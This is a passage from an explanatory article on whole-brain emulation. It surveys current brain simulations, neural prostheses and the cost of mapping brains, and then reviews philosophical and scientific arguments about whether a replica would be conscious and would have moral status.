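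In 2024, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worm's activity without modelling its biology. The best networks predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how the errors shrank as the data grew.

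The fly model succeeded where models of the simpler worm have struggled partly because its test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a neuron would become active or a reflex would occur, whereas the worm researchers tried to predict the size of responses across the whole head. Most worm neurons also use graded voltages, so a small error in one cell can pass to the next without a threshold to remove it. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly in circuits that rely heavily on chemicals outside synapses.

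### Models with as many neurons as a large brain

Researchers have no complete connectome of a mammal to start from. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of a mouse's visual cortex. In November 2025, its researchers and colleagues in Japan simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer.

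The model divides each neuron, including its dendrites, into many compartments. Its wiring comes from databases of cell types and maps of which regions send axons to which, and a program placed the individual synapses by rule. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. The team mainly showed that a simulation this detailed can run at a useful speed. They did not show that the model could see or control a body, and it had no long-term learning or neuromodulators.

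In 2024 Wenlian Lu, Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simpler model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics chips. They used MRI scans of a person to set how strongly the model's regions were connected, and a program to select which neurons to link. One simulated second took roughly one to two minutes to run, depending on how often the neurons fired.

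The Fudan team found that the model's activity closely matched brain scans taken at rest, and also tested the model on a visual task. But the team had adjusted the model to fit scan data, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about something new. The scans are also coarse. A cube of cortex 3 millimetres wide contains about 400,000 neurons at the density of the human sample described earlier, and very different patterns of spikes in those neurons could produce the same scan.

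Researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre then ran a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, on the JUPITER supercomputer. Tangermann describes the run as showing that such a network could fit on the machine, and reports neither its speed nor any task it performed. No map of 100 trillion human synapses exists, so the researchers must have generated the connections from rules rather than tracing them from a brain.

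| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Fudan model | JUPITER demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | nearly 10 million | 86 billion | 20 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | about 2,700 | about 560 | 5,000 |
| Source of the wiring | Cell databases, maps of regions and rules | MRI scans and rules | Rules |

Thomas Nowotny's distinction between a simulation the size of a brain and a simulation of the brain applies to all three models. A short program can generate 100 trillion random connections from a few rules and a starting number that together take up perhaps a few kilobytes. Listing the targets of 100 trillion real synapses would take about 450 terabytes. The list would include much of what makes one brain different from another, and adding neurons to a generated network does not supply that information.

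Simulations of this size are still useful because they let researchers study activity without the distortions caused by shrinking a network. They also show that today's computers can simulate networks this large. The fly model has about 700,000 times fewer neurons than a human brain, but it is better evidence about replication because researchers can compare its wiring and predictions with a real fly.

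### Electronic parts in living nervous systems

Researchers can also test whether a different material can perform a neuron's function by replacing a living part. The most successful example is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. It bypasses damaged hair cells in the inner ear, which normally turn sound into nerve signals. A processor divides sound into frequency bands, and up to about 22 electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve directly.

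A healthy ear has about 3,500 of the hair cells that send most of these signals to the brain. The implant replaces them with fewer than 1% as many channels, yet many users can follow a conversation in a quiet room. They have much more difficulty with background noise and music. In 1995 Robert Shannon and colleagues found that people with normal hearing could understand speech well from only three bands of noise whose loudness followed the original sound. This helps explain why so few channels are enough to understand speech.

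The cochlear implant shows that a brain can use signals from a machine that copies very little of the original tissue. However, the implant replaces part of a sense organ, and the living brain still interprets the speech. Most users need months of practice, which suggests that the brain's adaptation matters at least as much as the device's imitation of the ear.

Memory prostheses come closer to replacing part of the brain. In 2011 Theodore Berger and colleagues recorded neurons in one part of the rat hippocampus and built a mathematical model that predicted firing in the next part. When a drug disrupted the hippocampus, the rats did worse on a memory task. Stimulating the second part in the pattern the model specified restored much of their performance.

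Robert Hampson, Berger and colleagues tried a similar method in 2018 on patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epileptic seizures. The patients' scores on picture-memory tests improved by about a third. The device stimulated the hippocampus but did not replace it, so the result suggests that a model can capture some useful patterns of activity, but not that a chip can store a person's memories.

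Other researchers have built substitutes for single neurons. In 2019 Kamal Abu-Hassan, Alain Nogaret and colleagues made silicon circuits that imitate the ion channels of two kinds of rat neuron, one from the hippocampus and one that helps control breathing. Given the same input currents, the circuits responded almost exactly as the living cells did. Each used about 140 nanowatts, so one for each of the human brain's 86 billion neurons would use about 12,000 watts in total, about 600 times as much as the brain, before counting synapses. The circuits did not reproduce the cells' dendrites or chemical signals.

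In 2000, Attila Szücs and colleagues connected an electronic neuron to living neurons from a lobster's pyloric circuit, whose rhythm they had disrupted by isolating the cells. The mixed group recovered the normal rhythm. This is a small version of the gradual replacement that Chalmers imagines. But the device exchanged current with its neighbours through electrodes, as an electrical junction would, so it did not have to release or detect any neurotransmitter, which Cao and Chirimuuta consider the hardest part of the replacement.

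### Too few measurements of activity and molecules

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Better chips would ease the memory bottleneck described earlier, but researchers still wouldn't know which values to put into the model.

Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers have recorded from about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae, about half the neurons in worms and about a million neurons in mice, or roughly 1% of the mouse brain. Most of these recordings track calcium, typically at 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate spikes milliseconds apart. Electrodes can detect single spikes, but usually in only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons.

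To compare methods, Zanichelli and colleagues multiply the number of neurons recorded by the number of measurements per second, counting at most 200. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse 200 times a second would give 14 billion measurements a second. Recording a million neurons at two images a second would give 2 million, or one seven-thousandth as many. Recording for longer would not close this gap, because most neurons and the activity between images would still go unrecorded.

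Measuring chemistry is harder still. Electron microscopes reveal little about which receptors and ion channels a cell has, and sensors for living brains detect only a few of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons. Expansion microscopy may help by swelling preserved tissue with a polymer until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish synapses. Coloured labels can mark particular proteins at the same time. But the method works only on dead tissue, so it can't show how the chemistry changes while an animal learns.

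Ruohan Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about human brains in a 2026 review. According to The Brighter Side's *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they propose grading a brain model by how much measured data constrains it instead of by its number of neurons. By that standard, the human-sized networks would rank far below the fly model.

Nobody expects to record a whole mammalian brain at this level soon, so the small-animal studies that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend have a second purpose. Researchers could use them to learn how structure determines activity, then predict how a mammal's neurons behave from their shape and molecules. This plan depends on the rules found in small animals also holding in large ones. The crab and worm findings give some reason to doubt that they do, though richer molecular data might reduce the doubt.

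### What mapping a brain would cost

The first map of the worm's wiring cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the cost to approach $1 per neuron by 2030. They budget $1 billion for a mouse (about $14 per neuron) and $100 billion for a human (about $1.20 per neuron).

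Cost per neuron is only a rough guide, because the cost of imaging depends on the volume of tissue. Of the two cubic-millimetre samples described earlier, the human one had about eight times as much tissue per neuron as the mouse one.

Cost estimates for the mouse also differ widely. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks the whole job could be done in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, coloured protein labels that distinguish neighbouring neurons, and Google's tracing software PATHFINDER. He says the software allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres, so proofreading one at that rate would take about 7.4 million hours. Even if imaging were free,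 $100 million would cover less than $14 an hour, so his figure seems to depend on further automation.

A working model of a brain would cost more than a map of its connections. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for an animal with fewer than a million neurons, at least $1 billion for a mouse and at least $10 billion for a human. The human figure can only be a minimum, since they allow $100 billion for the connectome alone.

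The Allen Institute reports an estimate that full emulations of a zebrafish larva and a fruit fly will take three to eight years, and a human emulation a few decades. The neuroscientists in the survey described earlier were far less optimistic, with a median estimate of around 2045 for emulating even the worm.

### Predicting activity without copying the brain

In November 2026, Stanford University announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an artificial network to predict their brain activity. Private donors are paying for it, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that doubts remain about whether it is feasible and scientifically useful.

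Participants will do tasks such as watching and describing scenes in two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine will show where blood flow changes, to about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors on the head will track brain activity by the millisecond. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) says the team will test the model on conditions it was not trained on and on other groups' data, and compare it with simpler models. If the model passes, it will have predicted things about human brains that the brain-sized simulations have not.

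The model would still be a simulation, not an emulation. The smallest region the MRI scanner can distinguish is one cubic millimetre, which in human cortex contains about 15,000 neurons. The team hopes that combining both kinds of scan with detailed records of behaviour will let the model infer activity at a finer scale than either scanner measures, perhaps as fine as implanted electrodes could record. Predicting new scans well would not confirm that these inferences are correct, because many patterns of spikes are compatible with the same scans. The team would have to compare the inferences with recordings from implanted electrodes, which doctors place in only small parts of some patients' brains.

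## Whether a replica would be conscious

A replica that copied a person's processing exactly would say that it saw red and felt pain, whether or not it had any experience, because the processing produces its speech. So we can accept that a replica would match a brain's behaviour, and even its inner steps, and still doubt that it would feel anything. The doubt is about phenomenal consciousness, the fact that seeing red or having a headache feels like something to the person. Philosophers call the particular qualities of these experiences qualia.

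### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any system reproducing a conscious brain's pattern of cause and effect, in enough detail to determine everything the brain would do, has the same experiences as that brain. His argument uses the gradual replacement described earlier and assumes that behaviour stays the same throughout.

1. Suppose that the final, all-silicon version, which he calls Robot, has no experience at all.
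2. The original person is at a basketball game, with a vivid experience of red and yellow uniforms and a throbbing headache.
3. Every version in between talks and acts exactly as the original does.
4. Somewhere in the series, then, experience either vanishes at once or fades.
5. If it vanishes at once, swapping a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that, and any particular point for it would be arbitrary.
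6. If it fades, someone in the middle, called Joe, sees only a pale pink and feels only a twinge. Yet Joe sincerely reports bright red and a bad headache. He is awake, attentive and rational, and he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
7. Both outcomes are implausible, so the supposition in step 1 is probably false.

When experience fades in ordinary life, for example as we fall asleep, our abilities fade with it, whereas Joe can still tell apart shades that supposedly look the same to him.

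Searle imagined a different outcome in 1992. The patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that this horror would be a new belief, and that nothing in the patient's head could correspond to it, because the remaining neurons are firing just as they would have without the replacement.

He does not claim to have proved his principle, and his conclusion is about what the laws of nature require, not what logic requires. Experience might be something more than the pattern of causes and still accompany that pattern wherever it occurs.

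### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot is conscious, it might see blue where the original person sees red. Joe's case does not exclude this, because someone partway from red to blue could still be right about how vivid and varied his colours are. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, in which the replacement happens in ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one step must change the experience noticeably. He imagines building that tenth in silicon, installing it beside the matching neurons, and adding a switch that puts one or the other in control.

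Flipping the switch should turn the person's red experience blue. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person notices nothing, even if the colour flips back and forth while he is paying full attention to it. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than Joe's mistake. He adds that the molecules in our own neurons are always changing, so if a change of material could alter experience unnoticed, the colours we experience might be changing now.

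He acknowledges that the argument allows differences too small to notice, and that it does not directly cover a replica that runs much faster or slower than a brain, since nobody could switch such a circuit into a living one. Most large brain simulations so far have had this speed difference. He answers that we could run the test on a version adjusted to normal speed, and that it would be odd if speed alone changed what red looks like.

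### Could a person fail to notice?

Both arguments depend on the claim that a rational, attentive person would notice a large change in experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, rejects this claim for the dancing case. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same.

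He also thinks the fading argument has an "audience problem", which the forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* describes. The argument is meant for people who doubt that Robot is conscious. They already distrust what Robot says about its experience, so they have little reason to trust what Joe, who is half silicon, says about his.

Chalmers answers that Joe, unlike Robot, has experiences and a working mind with which to judge them. According to Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Ned Block objected in 2023 that this assumes too much. If Joe's introspection gives false results, something in him is malfunctioning. Insisting that he must be healthy because he functions like the original assumes that only function matters.

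People can be very wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not, but his reply relies on the idea of impairment that Block disputes.

Mogensen looks for a way to avoid both vanishing and fading. If someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time, it becomes unclear at some point whether a bronze statue of Aristotle is still there, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. If an experience is a pattern of activity in a living brain, it could similarly become unclear whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, but he would clearly not have a fainter one. Then nobody in the series would be both definitely conscious and badly mistaken.

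Mogensen's solution requires that consciousness can have borderline cases, which many philosophers deny. It also requires each part of an experience to depend on the whole. Otherwise, someone who had only the neurons for vision replaced would hear and feel normally but see nothing, and would not notice.

### The partial-brain argument

In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah disputes the claim about noticing with a different thought experiment. He is defending the idea that computation gives rise to minds against critics who had used a version of the replacement argument to oppose it. In their version, each new part plays back a fixed series of outputs that happens to be right on this occasion. By Chalmers's reasoning, a brain made entirely of these parts would be conscious. But it would not be performing the brain's computation, because it would have given the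 same outputs whatever had happened.

Mallah responds by removing parts instead of replacing them:

1. Take out a small piece of the brain and feed the rest exactly the signals that the piece would have sent, by luck or by prediction.
2. The rest of the brain carries on as if nothing had happened.
3. Repeat this until only a scrap of tissue remains, and then nothing.
4. A scrap of tissue cannot support a full human experience, so the experience must have shrunk along the way.
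5. At no stage could the remaining brain register the loss, because its own activity never changed.

For instance, the visual areas could be gone while the areas that form the judgement "I see red" work normally. Mallah concludes that a mind is not always a good judge of its own consciousness. If he is right, the replacement argument fails both as support for computational views and as an objection to them, but its failure doesn't show that a silicon brain would lack experience.

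Chalmers could reply that a partial brain no longer has the original organisation. A working chip would have sent different signals if the person had looked at something else, whereas the outside source sends the right signals only on this occasion. This reply protects his principle from a counterexample, but it does less to support the premise about noticing, because the areas that make the judgement receive the same signals in both cases. He would have to explain why the signals the source would have sent on other occasions affect whether the judgement is reliable now.

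### The Chinese room and the simulated storm

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the characters by shape. He gets so good at following the rules that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do, yet he understands no Chinese. The argument is about understanding, but philosophers often extend it to conscious experience.

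Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outside the room, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can reply that there would then be two systems in one head, and that asking the English-speaking one tells us nothing about the other. Searle finds this incredible because the second system has only rules about which squiggle follows which, and the two sides disagree about whether following such rules could amount to understanding.

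Searle also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaced the computer with a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, one valve for each synapse, and concluded that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything. But if the brain has 100 trillion synapses and each receives one spike a second, a man working one valve a second would need about 3 million years to reproduce one second of activity, so our intuitions about such a system may be unreliable. Chalmers points out that 10¹¹ neurons produce experience, which is just as surprising as such a system producing it.

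Searle also points out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, makes the same point about a simulated furnace, which cannot heat a real house. He thinks we are tempted to treat minds differently only because nobody but the thinker can observe thinking, so we cannot check a simulated mind the way we can check that the house is still cold.

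But some simulations are also instances of what they simulate. A simulated calculator that adds 47 and 38 gives a real answer, 85, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. Chalmers puts minds in this group because he thinks that they, unlike digestion, depend only on the pattern of cause and effect, which a sufficiently detailed simulation reproduces. For experience, he supports this claim in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* with the dancing qualia argument, so his reply to Searle is only as strong as that argument.

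Searle says that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, but he does not identify those powers.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed an exact account of the causal powers that matter. His integrated information theory, introduced in 2004, starts from features that he takes every experience to have, such as being unified and specific. From these he infers what a physical system must be like to have them. In his view, its parts must affect one another so that the whole constrains its own past and future states more than the parts do separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much more.

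To calculate Φ, we divide the system in two, replace one part's influence on the other with random noise, and measure how much difference that makes. We repeat this for every possible cut and keep the smallest difference. If two on-off units each copy the other's last state, cutting either link leaves one unit's next state equally likely to be on or off, a loss of about one bit. If instead unit A copies an outside signal and unit B copies A, B has no influence on A, so cutting in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero.

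The same is true of any network whose signals run only forward, however many connections it has. Loops therefore matter more than the number of connections. Tononi and his colleagues cite the cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons but whose loss leaves people conscious. Unlike the cortex, it consists largely of separate modules with few loops between them. Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, though, because a system of n units has 2ⁿ − 2 such cuts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a worm with 300 neurons.

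A conventional computer scores low on this measure, whatever program it runs. Φ depends on how the transistors affect one another. The simulated neurons in an emulation form loops, but physically they are numbers in a memory, and a processor fetches a few of them at a time. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a four-unit system that formed one integrated whole, and a simple computer of more than a hundred units that simulated it perfectly. In their analysis, the computer divided into small fragments, each with little Φ. According to the theory, a perfect emulation of a human brain on such a machine would have almost no experience.

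Hardware whose physical parts were connected in loops like the brain's could have a great deal of integrated information. Existing neuromorphic chips may not qualify, because many of them make their artificial neurons take turns on shared digital circuits. Chalmers disagrees about conventional computers, arguing that the voltages representing two neurons do influence each other in the right pattern, even though the influence passes through a processor.

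In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough network of simple logic gates in a regular arrangement could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. He took this as a reason to reject the theory, but Tononi accepted that such a network would be conscious.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support a theory that ties consciousness to loops. Any network with loops has an equivalent without them for a limited period. Instead of letting signals return to the same neurons, we build a fresh copy of the network for every time step and pass the signals from each copy to the next. Unfolding one second of a human brain in steps of a millisecond would take 1,000 copies, or 86 trillion neurons. The argument then runs:

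1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report or otherwise do.
2. The original network and the unfolded one give the same outputs for the same inputs, so they make the same reports.
3. Integrated information theory implies that the first may be highly conscious and that the second is not conscious at all.
4. If reports are good evidence, the theory is wrong about the unfolded network. If they are not, no experiment can test the theory.

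Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that this argument assumes the functionalist view that systems with the same outputs deserve the same verdict about consciousness. They would test the theory first on humans, whose reports of experience we have independent reason to trust, and apply it to stranger systems only once it had succeeded. Physicists similarly use well-tested theories to describe the inside of a black hole. Doerig and his colleagues answered in 2022 that first-person evidence doesn't help, because an unfolded copy of a researcher would describe her experiences in the same words.

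The defence is reasonable, since nobody has an unfolded brain and scientists rarely demand that every consequence of a theory be testable. But it makes the conclusion about computers depend on how well the theory does in people, where the results are mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium reported brain recordings from 256 people looking at images. The recordings did not show the sustained synchronisation at the back of the cortex that the theory predicted, although some findings also conflicted with its main rival, global workspace theory.

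Anyone who thinks a silicon replica would make all the same reports without having experience faces a version of this problem, whether or not they accept this theory.

### Biological views

The neuroscientist Anil Seth connects consciousness with being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he starts from the brain's most basic job, keeping the body alive, which it does by constantly predicting and adjusting variables such as heart rate and blood chemistry. He thinks emotion and the sense of being a self arise from this regulation. The process extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves and have no clear division between software and hardware. Seth concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but becomes more plausible as machines grow more like brains or living things.

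An emulation could include a simulated body for the emulated brain to regulate. A functionalist might think that was enough for consciousness, while Seth would say that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The evidence can't easily settle this. Every creature we are confident is conscious is alive and has a complex nervous system, so we can't tell which feature matters.

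Block's *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025) distinguishes the role a mechanism plays in a computation from the biology that carries it out. For example, a synapse's role might be to pass on a signal at a third of its strength, while the biology is the release and binding of a transmitter. A sophisticated program may have a better claim to consciousness than a simple animal if only roles matter, but the animal has the better claim if the biology matters. Block argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that the biology matters. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that the brain's mixture of electrical and chemical signalling might be essential to consciousness. If it is, a replica that stored transmitter levels as numbers would lack something that consciousness requires.

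Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2026) accept that the brain computes, but think it differs from digital machines in three ways. Brains combine discrete spikes with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Their large-scale and small-scale processes shape each other, so no level can be fully described on its own. And their limited energy supply affects how they compute at every level. If the second point is right, brains would lack the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom think emulation needs. But Milinkovic and Aru say that all three features could in principle exist in nonliving material.

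Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, take the stricter view that a conscious subject must be a living body that maintains itself. They regard an AI as an artefact without any experience, however well it mimics emotion. Their reasoning rests on a general theory of reality that treats experience as fundamental and that few neuroscientists share. They concede that observations alone cannot decide between such theories.

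These views differ in what they exclude:

| View | Brain emulation on a conventional computer | Other artificial media |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Conscious if it keeps the brain's detailed pattern of causes | Conscious on the same condition |
| Searle | Running the program is not enough | Possible with causal powers equal to the brain's |
| Integrated information theory | Almost no experience | Possible with the right physical loops |
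| Seth | Unlikely | More plausible if lifelike |
| Block | Not conscious if the biology is essential | Depends on which biological mechanisms are essential |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Lacks the required features | Possible |
| Bekkers and Ciaunica | Not conscious | Not conscious unless alive |

Most of the sceptical views therefore count against consciousness in today's digital computers, but not in every artificial medium. Bekkers and Ciaunica exclude every machine that is not alive, and Block's suggestion might too, depending on the mechanism. A view that also excluded artificial life would have to tie experience to something like carbon itself. Campero and colleagues mention this possibility, on which even a perfect silicon duplicate of a person would feel nothing, but they think defenders of biological views are more likely to say that carbon is simply a better building material.

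Even if functionalism is false, an emulation could still be conscious, because experience might depend on some physical property that brains and digital hardware share.

### What experts think

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle, and 65% that someone will have created one by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to support experience, but expected the first digital mind to be a machine-learning system.

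The sample was small, and Caviola and Saad recruited much of it through digital-minds research groups and AI policy organisations. They warn that it probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence of what people already working on such questions think than of what neuroscientists or philosophers in general think. It also does not mean that respondents would give an emulation on today's hardware a 90% chance of being conscious.

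Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, show how much such probabilities depend on prior commitments. They built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in different kinds of theory. For current language models, its output ranged from below 1% to about 80% depending on the assumptions, and they stress that this range is not an estimate of the true probability. A faithful brain emulation would remove some of the uncertainty, because it would match a conscious brain's computations by design, but the dispute over whether computation is enough for consciousness would remain.

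### Moral status

If a replica can suffer, how people treat it matters morally. On Chalmers's view, an accurate emulation of a person would have much the same claim to protection as the person. Switching it off could harm it, and so could the experiments described earlier, in which researchers remove one detail at a time to see what goes wrong. Chandaria and colleagues note that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries about the scale of suffering, since people could copy a suffering system many times and run it at high speed.

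Under integrated information theory, the same emulation would have almost no such claim on a conventional computer, but might have a strong one on hardware with the right loops. Moving it between machines could therefore create or end a conscious subject without changing its output. For Searle, the program alone would not give the emulation a claim, but the machine's causal powers might. Seth, Block, and Milinkovic and Aru give reasons to doubt that a digital emulation would have interests of its own, but leave room for concern about machines built differently. Bekkers and Ciaunica conclude that unplugging an AI is not an act of harm, even if it begs to continue.

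Experience may not be the only thing that matters morally, though most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a computer without it could have any welfare. Wrongly denying that replicas are conscious may lead people to cause suffering on a large scale, while wrongly accepting it may divert resources and legal protection from humans and animals that can suffer. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* raises the further worry of a future filled with simulated people who seem conscious but feel nothing. Someone who gave up a living brain to become one of them would have died, even though the replica would say that the procedure had worked.
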